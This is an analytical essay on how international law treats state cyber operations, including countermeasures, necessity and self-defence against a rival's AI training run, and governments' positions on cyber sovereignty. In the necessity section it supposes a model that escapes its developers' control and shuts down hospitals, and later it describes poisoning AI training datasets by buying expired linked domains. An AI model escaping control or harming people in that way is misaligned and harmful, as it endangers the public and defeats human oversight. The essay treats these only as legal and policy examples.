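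Supporters argue that it would be unfair if only states with strong cyber forces could use countermeasures. They also point out that allies may defend one another against an armed attack. But the International Court of Justice rejected that comparison in the Nicaragua case. It held that Nicaragua's alleged support for rebels in neighbouring countries could justify countermeasures only by those countries, not by the United States. The precedent is imperfect because American conduct included force and the neighbours had not asked the United States to act. Chen and colleagues still think it sounder to assume that countermeasures on another state's behalf are not yet permitted.

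Dias concludes that a third state may still help the victim take its own countermeasures, as long as the help breaks no other rule. Canada also accepts technical and legal assistance, but leaves the decision on how to respond to the victim. So an American agency could give a smaller ally intelligence about the site, and perhaps the tools to halt it, without carrying out the operation itself. If the ally had misjudged the theft, however, the agency might share responsibility for an unlawful attack.

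### Necessity and the fear of a rival's AI

A state can plead necessity even if the target state has done nothing unlawful. Under Article 25 of the 2001 Articles, a state may break an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest against "a grave and imminent peril". The act must not seriously impair an essential interest of the target state or of the international community. A state that contributed to the situation cannot use the plea.

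CCDCOE's *Plea of necessity* collects the positions of eight governments that accept the plea for cyber operations or do not rule it out: the Czech Republic, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. Sweden adds that the plea will rarely be available. Britain, the United States, China and Russia are not on the list.

The plea of necessity is attractive to a government worried about AI because it can justify harm to innocent countries. Norway gives the example of an injured state that disrupts an attack running through infrastructure in a third country, even if this violates that country's sovereignty. Germany and the Netherlands do not require the state invoking necessity to know who caused the danger. A could therefore invoke necessity against a site in C, where a plea of countermeasures would probably fail.

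A would find it hardest to show that the peril is imminent. The Dutch government says damage need not have happened yet but must be imminent and "objectively verifiable". The Czech government says the peril must be clearly established on the evidence reasonably available. A's evidence would consist largely of forecasts of what the finished model could do and how B's government would use it. Intelligence might show that a training run will finish next month, but A would still have to show that harm from the finished model is imminent.

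A could cite the Danube case in reply. The International Court of Justice accepted that a distant peril may count as imminent if it is certain and inevitable. But it rejected Hungary's claim that environmental dangers justified abandoning the dams, because it found those dangers too uncertain. Some writers on AI risk regard catastrophe as nearly inevitable if anyone builds superintelligence, AI far better than people at almost every cognitive task. If A could prove that, it would meet the test. At present it could show only that experts disagree, which is closer to Hungary's position.

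German officials treat gravity more flexibly. The more important an interest is to the basic functioning of the state, the less grave the peril has to be. This helps A, because national survival is its most important interest, but it relaxes only the gravity requirement, so a very severe danger may still be too remote.

The "only way" requirement is also a serious obstacle, because A could negotiate, restrict chip exports, or protect the systems it fears losing. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford suggests that countries behind in AI could probably harden their nuclear systems enough to keep a credible second strike, meaning the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Wildeford also thinks China could stay competitive by stealing American models. Governments that regard copying model weights as lawful espionage would have to count such theft as a lawful alternative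 to sabotage.

If A fears that B's company will lose control of its model, stealing the model would not help, because a second copy would not make the world safer. A therefore has a better argument in this case that it must stop the training. It would still have to explain why warning B, sharing its evidence or asking for an inspection would not work.

Sabotage effective enough to remove the danger may still be unjustified because it impairs an essential interest of B. Halting one commercial site for a month probably would not do so. Crippling B's whole AI industry might, particularly if B's armed forces and economy depend on that industry. A can hardly argue both that advanced AI decides the fate of nations and that B has no essential interest in developing it. If A is racing to build the same technology, B can also argue that A helped to create the peril.

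Even if the plea succeeds, Article 27 leaves open whether A must compensate B for material loss, so A might still owe the company for its idle chips. The plea also does not excuse breaches of peremptory norms, which are rules that states cannot set aside. Dias includes the ban on force among these norms, and France says that its measures in a state of necessity would remain peaceful.

The plea of necessity is more convincing once an AI system is already causing harm. For example, a model on B's servers might escape its developers' control and start shutting down hospitals in A, while B's government is unable to stop it. A would know what the harm is and might have only hours to act. If A switched off the servers remotely, it would have a good claim of necessity, even though nobody had committed an armed attack and A might not be able to show that B had done anything unlawful. Latent sabotage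 is a much weaker case. Kurosaki notes that a hidden flaw in a model is hard to present as a grave and imminent peril, and the same is true of a model that is only expected to become dangerous.

### Could a training run be an armed attack?

Self-defence is the only one of these justifications that permits force. A would need it to bomb the data centre, or to overheat the chips if that counts as force. Corn and Jensen expect most cyber sabotage to stay below the threshold of force, where a state does not need to invoke self-defence. They add that debates about imminence can then "quickly fall away".

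Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice limited that term to the gravest uses of force. The United States has long rejected this limit. Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, said in 2012 that the right of self-defence potentially applies against any illegal use of force.

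The American view gives little help to a state that wants to stop a training run, because training uses no force. It may help the victim of the sabotage more. If American forces overheated chips in B and this was an unlawful use of force, B could quote Koh to claim a right to respond with force, though the response would have to be necessary and proportionate. On the usual reading, B would probably have no such right.

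Many governments accept that a state may act in self-defence shortly before an attack. Lawyers often begin with the *Caroline*, a steamer that British forces destroyed in American waters in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. The American government replied that self-defence requires an instant and overwhelming need that leaves no choice of means. Modern versions of this test are looser. In 2017 George Brandis, then Australia's Attorney-General, said that a state may act when the attacker is clearly committed to an armed attack and the victim would otherwise lose its last chance to defend itself effectively.

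The idea of a last opportunity appeals to people who fear superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that building superintelligence could be considered an act of war, because a state with AI-designed "superweapons" might become overwhelmingly powerful. On this view, a rival that waited for an actual attack would be acting too late.

But this addresses only half of Brandis's test, which also requires the attacker to be committed to an attack. B's company may intend only to sell software, and even a government that wants overwhelming power may plan to use it for bargaining or deterrence. If the prospect of becoming too weak to resist were enough to justify force, states could lawfully have attacked one another over most large rearmament programmes.

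When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, it said that Iraq would use the reactor to make nuclear weapons, and that it had to act soon because a later strike would spread radioactivity. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter. The legal case for attacking a data centre is weaker than Israel's was, because the model being trained there may have thousands of peaceful uses and nobody can be sure beforehand what it will be able to do.

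Some states have since taken a more permissive view. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States claimed a wider right to act against emerging threats, and Israel described its 2025 strikes on Iran as self-defence. A government that bombed a training site could cite these examples, but many states and lawyers reject the legal claims behind them, and they concern more familiar weapons than an AI model that does not yet exist.

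A claim of imminent attack could succeed on stronger facts. Suppose B's generals have ordered a first strike on A's nuclear forces, the model will direct it, and training ends in a few days. Sabotaging the training would then help prevent a planned attack, and the training site would be part of the preparations. A's claim would depend more on evidence of the order than on the model's capabilities.

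Self-defence is a weaker justification when the threat is loss of control, because a laboratory that accidentally releases a dangerous AI has not attacked anyone. A draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would address this by agreement. Under its Article XII, the parties would recognise that self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions" to prevent superintelligence anywhere on earth.

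Such a treaty could work as advance consent among its parties, and valid consent is a separate justification under the Commission's articles. A party that had accepted protective measures could hardly call them unlawful if other parties used them against its own secret project. A country that had refused to sign would not have consented, and the parties could not expand their right to attack it by agreeing among themselves that its research was a threat.

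### The effect of Chinese and Russian resistance

China urges caution in applying the law on the use of force to cyberspace, and Russia opposes extending existing rules to it automatically. Their objections, including those about the militarisation of cyberspace, cannot remove another state's right of self-defence. If a cyber operation killed thousands of people, the victim state could still rely on Article 51 of the UN Charter.

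Their resistance matters more for new claims. A broader customary right would need general practice that states accept as law, and a new reading of the Charter based on practice would need the agreement of its parties. An American claim that training superintelligence is an imminent attack would therefore face objections from two of the states it was most likely to concern. The state using force has to show that an exception applies, so the objecting states would not have to prove that their reading was universally accepted.

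The resistance also limits what China can consistently say. If China bombed an American training site, the United States could quote China's own warnings against treating cyberspace as a battlefield. Russia invoked Article 51 for its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, so other governments may reasonably doubt that it holds a restrictive view of self-defence in general.

A state that uses force in self-defence must report it to the Security Council immediately. The Council can authorise action against a threat to peace before any armed attack occurs. This is the closest the Charter comes to providing a lawful basis for stopping a dangerous AI project by force. But China, Russia and the United States can each veto such a decision, including one directed at their own data centres.

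## Do governments choose the positions that suit them, and does it work?

A government that wants other states to respect a strict rule of sovereignty has to accept the same rule for its own agencies. Kurosaki describes a trade-off between protection from foreign intrusions and the freedom to operate in other countries' networks. If governments simply follow their interests, those with strong offensive capabilities should want a weak rule or none, and those that are mostly targets should want a strict one.

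This explains Britain, the United States and the African Union fairly well, but it needs further assumptions to explain France or China. The evidence is also thin. Governments give legal reasons for their positions, so most claims about their motives, including Kurosaki's, are inferences from what each government stands to gain.

| Government | What it has argued | Motive that outsiders infer | Does this fit the trade-off? |
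|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | International law contains no clearly established ban | Protecting GCHQ's operations | Yes |
| United States | States do not treat all intrusions as unlawful | Protecting the operations of the National Security Agency and Cyber Command | Yes |
| Japan | A breach of sovereignty is easier to prove than intervention | Keeping some room for its own cyberdefence | Partly |
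| France | Any cyberattack on French systems breaches sovereignty | Gaining a right to take countermeasures | Not obviously |
| African Union | Unauthorised access is unlawful even if it does no harm | Protecting states that are mostly targets | Yes |
| China | States are supreme over the networks on their territory | Control at home, and grounds for condemning American surveillance | No |
| Russia | Existing law has gaps that only new norms can fill | Limiting its adversaries' capabilities | Unclear |

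### Interests and positions

The best documentary evidence comes from the United States. Ney set out the Defense Department's view in 2020 while explaining to military lawyers how his office reviewed cyber operations. The office had already applied that view, which ties the legal position closely to the operations, though Ney may also have believed the argument. Kurosaki expects the American position to change if Chinese capabilities catch up, because a more exposed country gains more from the rule. That would be a good test of the theory, but few people outside the intelligence agencies could tell when Chinese capabilities had caught up.

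For Britain, Kurosaki quotes a former director of GCHQ, who called stealth and ambiguity "key attributes of cyber operations". The remark is about how operations work, not what the law permits. The 2021 submission is better evidence, because the government asserts near the beginning that states have a right to exercise their cyber capabilities. A GCHQ lawyer also helped explain the position at Chatham House in 2022. This suggests that the agency had a say, as one would expect in any country, but not that it determined the position.

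Japan accepts the rule, but according to Kurosaki, its version of the rule leaves room for "remote access and neutralization measures", and Japan now relies on that room. In these measures, the authorities enter an attacker's computers to stop an attack. Japan published its position in 2021 but passed the legislation for the measures only in 2025, so they can explain the position only if officials were already planning them by then.

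A state that seldom hacks abroad gives up little by calling all unauthorised access unlawful, and Kurosaki says that the African Union's members have overwhelmingly been targets. Finland came close to stating this motive in 2020, when it defended the rule as a protection for victims. Kurosaki also notes that Austria announced its position after a large cyberattack on its foreign ministry. But the attack came to light in January 2020 and the position paper appeared in April 2024, so it was not an immediate reaction.

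France is the hardest case for Kurosaki's explanation, which attributes the strict camp's preference to limited offensive capabilities. Kurosaki names France as a leader of that camp, but France has considerable offensive capabilities. In January 2019 the French armed forces minister publicly presented a doctrine for offensive cyber operations, and later that year the same ministry published France's strict view of sovereignty.

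A strict rule may suit a capable state for a different reason. Only the victim of an unlawful act may take countermeasures, and this right is more useful to a country that can hit back. France accepts both such a rule and countermeasures, so it has a legal basis for responding to many intrusions that Britain would have to treat as lawful. France also has to accept that some of its own intelligence work abroad may break the law as France describes it. French officials may not mind this much, because they don't have to admit to the spying.

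China's position puts it at a similar disadvantage. Kurosaki argues that the gap between what China and Russia say and what they do does not affect the argument about customary law. The gap is a bigger problem for the argument about motives, because China combines a strict rule with what Kurosaki calls one of the most prolific records of intrusion into foreign networks. The usual explanation is that China wants the rule mainly for use at home. *Sovereignty in Cyberspace from the Viewpoint of International Law* describes China and Russia as advocates of strict national control, and Russia's Information Security Doctrine commits the country to protecting its "information sovereignty".

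The trade-off theory can explain the strict positions of France and China if a government that expects to deny its operations loses little by adopting a strict rule. But Britain and the United States could have done the same. If a lenient position is evidence that a government wants to hack, and a strict position is also evidence of this because the government may plan to deny it, then no position could be evidence against the theory.

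The claim that governments choose the positions that suit them is easier to defend in a more modest form. A strict rule burdens governments whose lawyers have to approve operations in advance, because the lawyers would have to reject many operations or find a justification for each. This may explain why the United States has been so careful and China has not. France is harder to explain this way, because it also has military lawyers.

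### Tradition, alliances and conviction

Legal tradition explains some positions that national interests do not. Russian doctrine puts treaties above customary law, which fits Russia's demand for a convention. British lawyers asked for clear proof that states have a duty to stop others from using their territory for harmful operations, although such a duty would help Britain as a victim. They asked for less proof when they argued for a broad reading of coercion, so caution about customary law cannot be the whole explanation.

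NATO members have not reached a common view. The alliance recognised in 2014 that international law applies in cyberspace, but ComplexDiscovery reports that its members were slow to say what this meant in practice, and France and Britain ended up at opposite ends of the debate. The Five Eyes intelligence partners (Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) are closer to each other, and none of them holds the access-based view. Canada and New Zealand accept a rule of sovereignty but say an operation must cause significant harm to violate it. Shared operations or shared legal advice could explain this pattern.

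In *Cyber Statecraft and the Middle Ground*, Devanny and Laudrain (2026) study how Brazil, India and South Africa conduct cyber policy. They attribute each country's approach to its domestic politics, geopolitical situation and relative power, and to its leaders' idea of the country's role in the world. Their subject is wider than sovereignty, but their conclusion is a reason not to deduce a government's legal views from its hacking capabilities alone.

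Agnes Kasper, who heads the law branch at CCDCOE, told Plantera in *Where states draw the line in cyber law* that drafting a national position can involve the defence, foreign and interior ministries as well as technical bodies, and sometimes requires compromise. The published text may not be what any one ministry would have written alone. In the same interview, Liis Vihul, the Tallinn Manual's managing editor, said that some states do not want legal clarity because "ambiguity preserves flexibility".

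It is hard to tell whether officials believe a legal argument or merely find it useful, because they would write much the same paper either way. But a convenient position may be sincere, correct or both. Wheatley, for example, an academic with no operations to protect, concluded that most sabotage carried out from abroad does not violate sovereignty.

### The dispute over a law group

Kurosaki argues that the trade-off also affects which forums governments prefer. Supporters of the strict view have mostly used UN bodies open to every state, where broad participation gives their opinions the most weight. The effects-based view developed largely through the expert-led Tallinn Manual. The United States has invested in arrangements with its allies while opposing a separate group on law in the UN's Global Mechanism.

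Whether to create that group was one of the last disputes in the UN talks that ended in July 2025. The first revision of the final report proposed a thematic group devoted to international law, and the second left it out. According to Global Partners Digital's *The OEWG ends and a new UN cybersecurity permanent mechanism is born* (2025), European governments and the United States worried that the group would become a place to promote a binding treaty. African governments in particular replied that discussion would not commit anyone to an outcome. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, says many countries wanted the group and its opponents in effect vetoed it, as any state can when a body decides by consensus.

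The split over how to organise groups in the UN talks does not match the split over sovereignty. UNIDIR's *Regular Institutional Dialogue* (2026) lists France, Canada, Germany, Ireland and the EU among those that wanted groups on practical problems, each of which would also discuss law. Gronke and Steinbrecher add the United States. Russia, China and Singapore wanted groups based on the established topics of the talks, one of which is law. Egypt, Switzerland, Finland and South Africa were among those that tried to combine the two. France took the same side as the United States, although it accepts a strict rule of sovereignty that the United States has avoided. Singapore also accepts a rule of sovereignty but was closer to Russia.

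Opposition to a treaty explains this better than a wish to avoid discussing sovereignty. In July 2026, Switzerland proposed on behalf of 33 states, including France and Germany, that the new body discuss sovereignty and non-intervention first. The American motive is harder to identify, because keeping law out of a separate group served both to oppose a treaty and to avoid discussing sovereignty.

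Governments agreed on two groups, one for specific security challenges and one for helping countries build their capabilities. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, has scheduled their first meetings for 7 to 11 December 2026. The UN transcript shows that in July delegations were still working out how to organise them.

The negotiators also traded legal text. According to the Stimson Center, they cut previously agreed language reaffirming that international law applies, and a reference to a Red Cross resolution on protecting civilians. These cuts balanced the removal of references to a new treaty. Consensus reports written this way are poor evidence of what any particular government believes the law to be.

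### Does AI change the calculation?

In July 2026 Kurosaki argued that AI makes the trade-off much harder for states that have kept the rule weak. A legal position that lets a government enter other countries' networks also lets other governments enter its own. If another government copies a company's model weights without causing damage, the company's government may have no breach to complain about.

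Kurosaki contrasts this with how important the same governments consider AI. The British AI Opportunities Action Plan describes computing infrastructure as "critical strategic assets". A June 2026 executive order directs American agencies to prioritise the cyberdefence of AI systems. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a declaration that now has 24 signatories, including Britain, Japan and Australia. They promise to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure from "undue access, influence, or control". By January 2026, according to a CNAS index that Kurosaki cites, more than 50 countries had nearly 130 initiatives to build AI free from foreign control.

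Kurosaki concludes that customary law is moving towards the access-based view and that AI may speed this up, because powerful states are coming to share the interests of targets. Kurosaki says Washington can no longer put off choosing between its legal position and its AI policy, but does not say it must adopt the strict view.

The argument is persuasive about what the United States could lose, but AI also makes entering other people's networks more valuable. A government that fears a rival's AI project will want to know how advanced it is, and perhaps to stop it. A general ban on unauthorised access would cover American intrusions of this kind as well as Chinese theft. The country with the most advanced models probably has more to protect than to discover. For a country that is behind, stealing weights may be the cheapest way to catch up, so by the same reasoning it would have reason to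 prefer a more permissive rule.

There is also evidence of pressure toward looser rules. *Going on the offensive* (Bogaciov 2026), written for the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an industry group, finds that a growing number of governments are moving from defensive to offensive cyber strategies. If operations shape legal positions, these governments should want more latitude than before. Japan's interest in a strict rule, for example, may be weakening.

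The strict view would also protect AI less fully than Kurosaki suggests, because it does not cover data that someone corrupts outside the developer's network. Kurosaki cites researchers who showed that an attacker could have poisoned parts of the datasets behind major AI models for as little as $60. Their cheapest method was to buy expired web domains that the datasets still linked to and replace the content.

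### Are sanctions and indictments enough?

The United States can punish foreign hackers without showing a breach of international law. It has used indictments and sanctions for over a decade, beginning with charges against Chinese military officers in 2014. Kurosaki finds these measures inadequate because they punish hackers after the fact and do not protect the asset. Kurosaki adds that they rest on each country's domestic law, so several allies can impose sanctions at once without jointly finding that the intrusion broke international law. The allies would need such a finding for any collective response beyond retorsion.

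The objection about timing also applies to countermeasures, which come after the breach too. Suppose China stole an American company's weights and the United States took countermeasures to make China delete them. China could say it had deleted them, and the United States would have no reliable way to check. A legal right to respond might deter some theft, but so might the prospect of sanctions.

The objection about joint findings is stronger, because governments that agree an intrusion was unlawful can demand reparation and defend tougher measures to third countries. But the allies would first have to agree on the rule, and Britain, Japan and Australia do not share the access-based view. The victim would benefit most from a joint finding, which would not settle how the allies could respond, since France and Canada reject countermeasures on behalf of another state.

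In a dispute with China, American lawyers could use China's 2021 papers to show that China is being inconsistent, without accepting that the same rule applies to everyone. It would be harder for them to use the papers to justify countermeasures, because China would ask which rule the National Security Agency follows.

### Do export controls show a legal view?

Kurosaki regards American export controls, the 2026 executive order and Pax Silica as implicit claims that stealing model weights or poisoning training infrastructure is wrongful. The main example is the Biden administration's short-lived control on exporting advanced weights, which included a presumption against granting licences for most destinations.

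The export control on model weights does not establish opinio juris, which requires a belief about what international law permits or forbids. The control showed that American officials considered the weights important, but it set out when companies and individuals needed permission to send them abroad, not what other governments owed the United States. Governments have long restricted the export of weapon designs while treating their theft as ordinary espionage.

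Kurosaki concedes that domestic legislation is not in itself opinio juris, and relies on how governments justify it. Russia and China have laws on where certain data must be kept, and the EU restricts transfers of personal data. If all of them justify these laws by claiming a sovereign right over data on their territory, lawyers may eventually see a shared legal belief. But even Britain accepts that a state has authority over its territory. It denies only that entering a network there without consent is unlawful in itself, and a law about where companies store data does not address that.

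Pax Silica comes closer, because several governments agreed on a text about access by outsiders, but the word "undue" in that text need not mean unlawful. The Five Eyes agencies had another opportunity to address the law in June 2026, when they warned that advanced AI was transforming cyberattacks and defence within "months, not years". As Kurosaki points out, they did not mention the legal basis for responding to attacks on AI infrastructure. Governments that believed the law already protected that infrastructure would have had some reason to say so.

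### How much does a published position count?

A published position is fairly good evidence of what its government believes. According to *Methodology of identifying customary international law applicable to cyber activities*, there is little reason to doubt that many such statements express opinio juris, but practice from before the computer age still needs to be examined. Maddern writes that Kubo Macak, in a 2026 study, expects other states and international courts to rely increasingly on national positions, which would make the uncertainty about their weight matter more.

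Some positions are too tentative to prove much about the details. The Czech government says it will assess violations of sovereignty case by case because the law needs more state practice and opinio juris to clarify it, according to the Cyber Law Toolkit's *National position of the Czech Republic (2024)* (2024). A judge could cite the Czech position to show that the sovereignty rule exists, but it would only weakly support any exact threshold. Governments can also change their positions. UNIDIR calls them "dynamic", and New Zealand has already updated its own.

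Customary law also requires practice. A lawyer may count a published position as practice, but counting the same document as both practice and opinio juris makes a rule look better supported than it is. A government's agencies may secretly act against the position it published, and nobody can weigh practice that other states don't know about.

Kurosaki thinks so many states back the strict view that it is increasingly difficult to see it as anything other than the emerging customary rule, while accepting that custom is not decided by majority vote. Most of those states are counted because of a single African Union document, and most Western governments that accept a rule still require some harmful effect. It is safest to conclude only that a court could more easily find a customary rule against remote operations that cause serious physical damage than against mere entry, because nearly all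 supporters of the rule would condemn such damage.

A government's position can also start a debate without settling it. Estonia called for collective countermeasures in 2019, and other governments have since supported or opposed them. Delerue examines how such statements interact and how this may affect opinio juris and the development of customary law.

### Silence

More than 150 UN members have no national position of their own. The foreign ministries of Estonia and Japan have tried to reduce that number by helping to lead the project behind CCDCOE's *Handbook on Developing a National Position on International Law and Cyber Activities*, which drew on discussions with 46 states in Addis Ababa, Singapore and Washington in 2024. According to HaystackID's *University of Exeter and CCDCOE Publish Cyber Law Handbook*, the handbook warns that international law can treat silence as acquiescence.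 A government that says nothing might then be bound by an interpretation that does not reflect its interests.

There is a real risk that a state's silence will be taken as acceptance, but it is easy to exaggerate. The International Law Commission concluded in 2018 that failing to react to a practice can be evidence of accepting it as law, but only if the state was able to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. A government cannot react to an intrusion it never discovered, and another country's policy paper seldom calls for a reaction.

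The same conditions weaken Ney's argument from silence. He relied on the fact that many states had not publicly protested known intrusions. Their silence gives his argument some support if they knew who was responsible and still made no legal complaint, but much less if they were unsure of the culprit or protested in private.

### Does a breach weaken the rule?

States that call intrusions unlawful also seem to carry them out. Kurosaki reads the International Court of Justice's 1986 Nicaragua judgment to mean that a breach weakens a customary rule only if the state claims it had a right to act as it did. China denied responsibility for the theft of American personnel records from the Office of Personnel Management, and Russia denied the SolarWinds intrusion. Neither claimed a right to do what it was accused of, so on this reading the rule keeps its authority.

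The judgment supports only part of this. The Court held that a state confirms a rule when it appears to break the rule but defends itself by citing an exception within it. A state that denies the facts does not cite an exception. Russia could deny the SolarWinds intrusion while believing that such spying is lawful, so its denial is not evidence for or against the rule.

The Court also expected states generally to treat conduct inconsistent with a rule as a breach of that rule. States show little sign of doing this in cyberspace. A former CIA director regarded even the theft from the Office of Personnel Management as honourable spying. When Britain blamed Russia for NotPetya in February 2018, it said the attack showed disregard for Ukrainian sovereignty, but it did not accuse Russia of breaking a legal rule. China's and Russia's denials may not weaken the rule, but the two countries' victims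 have done little to reinforce it.

If states weaken a rule by claiming a right to do what it forbids, Britain's position may harm a strict rule more than China's denials do. Britain has publicly denied that the rule exists, and in 2022 a GCHQ lawyer told an audience at Chatham House that Britain does not consider copying another government's documents a breach of international law.

### Would Britain's dissent protect it?

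A state can sometimes escape a customary rule by objecting while the rule is still forming. Under the International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions, this persistent objector must express its objection clearly, make it known to other states, and maintain it. In a 1951 case over fishing waters, Britain relied on an alleged rule limiting how Norway could close off its bays. The International Court of Justice did not accept that the rule was general, and added that it would not apply to Norway anyway because Norway had always opposed it.

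Whether Britain can use the same defence depends on when the rule of sovereignty arose. Costa Rica's government, quoted in the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Applicability of international law*, holds that existing law applies to computers as it does to every other technology, and that practice specific to cyberspace only helps to work out the details and may eventually develop the law. If this is right, the rule was already in force by 1949, when the Court condemned British minesweeping in Albanian waters. Britain's objection in 2018 then came too late, because a state cannot exempt itself from an established rule by objecting to it.

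Britain has a better case if states are now making a new rule for remote operations. Wright objected early and in public, Britain added a reservation to NATO's doctrine in 2020, and the government repeated its view in 2021 and 2022. But Wright said that no such rule existed, which is not quite the same as refusing to be bound if one develops. Britain's recent UN statements also do not mention sovereignty. In July 2026 Britain referred generally to its earlier statements, which may be enough to maintain the objection, but repeating the objection expressly would be safer.

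Even a successful objection would bring limited benefits. It would exempt Britain but not an ally that had accepted the rule and took part in the same operation. Britain could hardly invoke the rule against others while claiming an exemption itself, so it would still have no claim under the rule if a foreign agency copied a British company's model weights. A state that found British hackers in its networks might also reject the exemption and take countermeasures. Britain would then have to persuade other governments, or a court with jurisdiction, that its objection was valid.

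If a strict rule of sovereignty formed, the United States would have more difficulty claiming this protection as a persistent objector. It has never clearly objected to such a rule, and it said in 2021 that some operations short of force and intervention could be unlawful. Its ambiguity does, however, let it accept a rule later without reversing itself.
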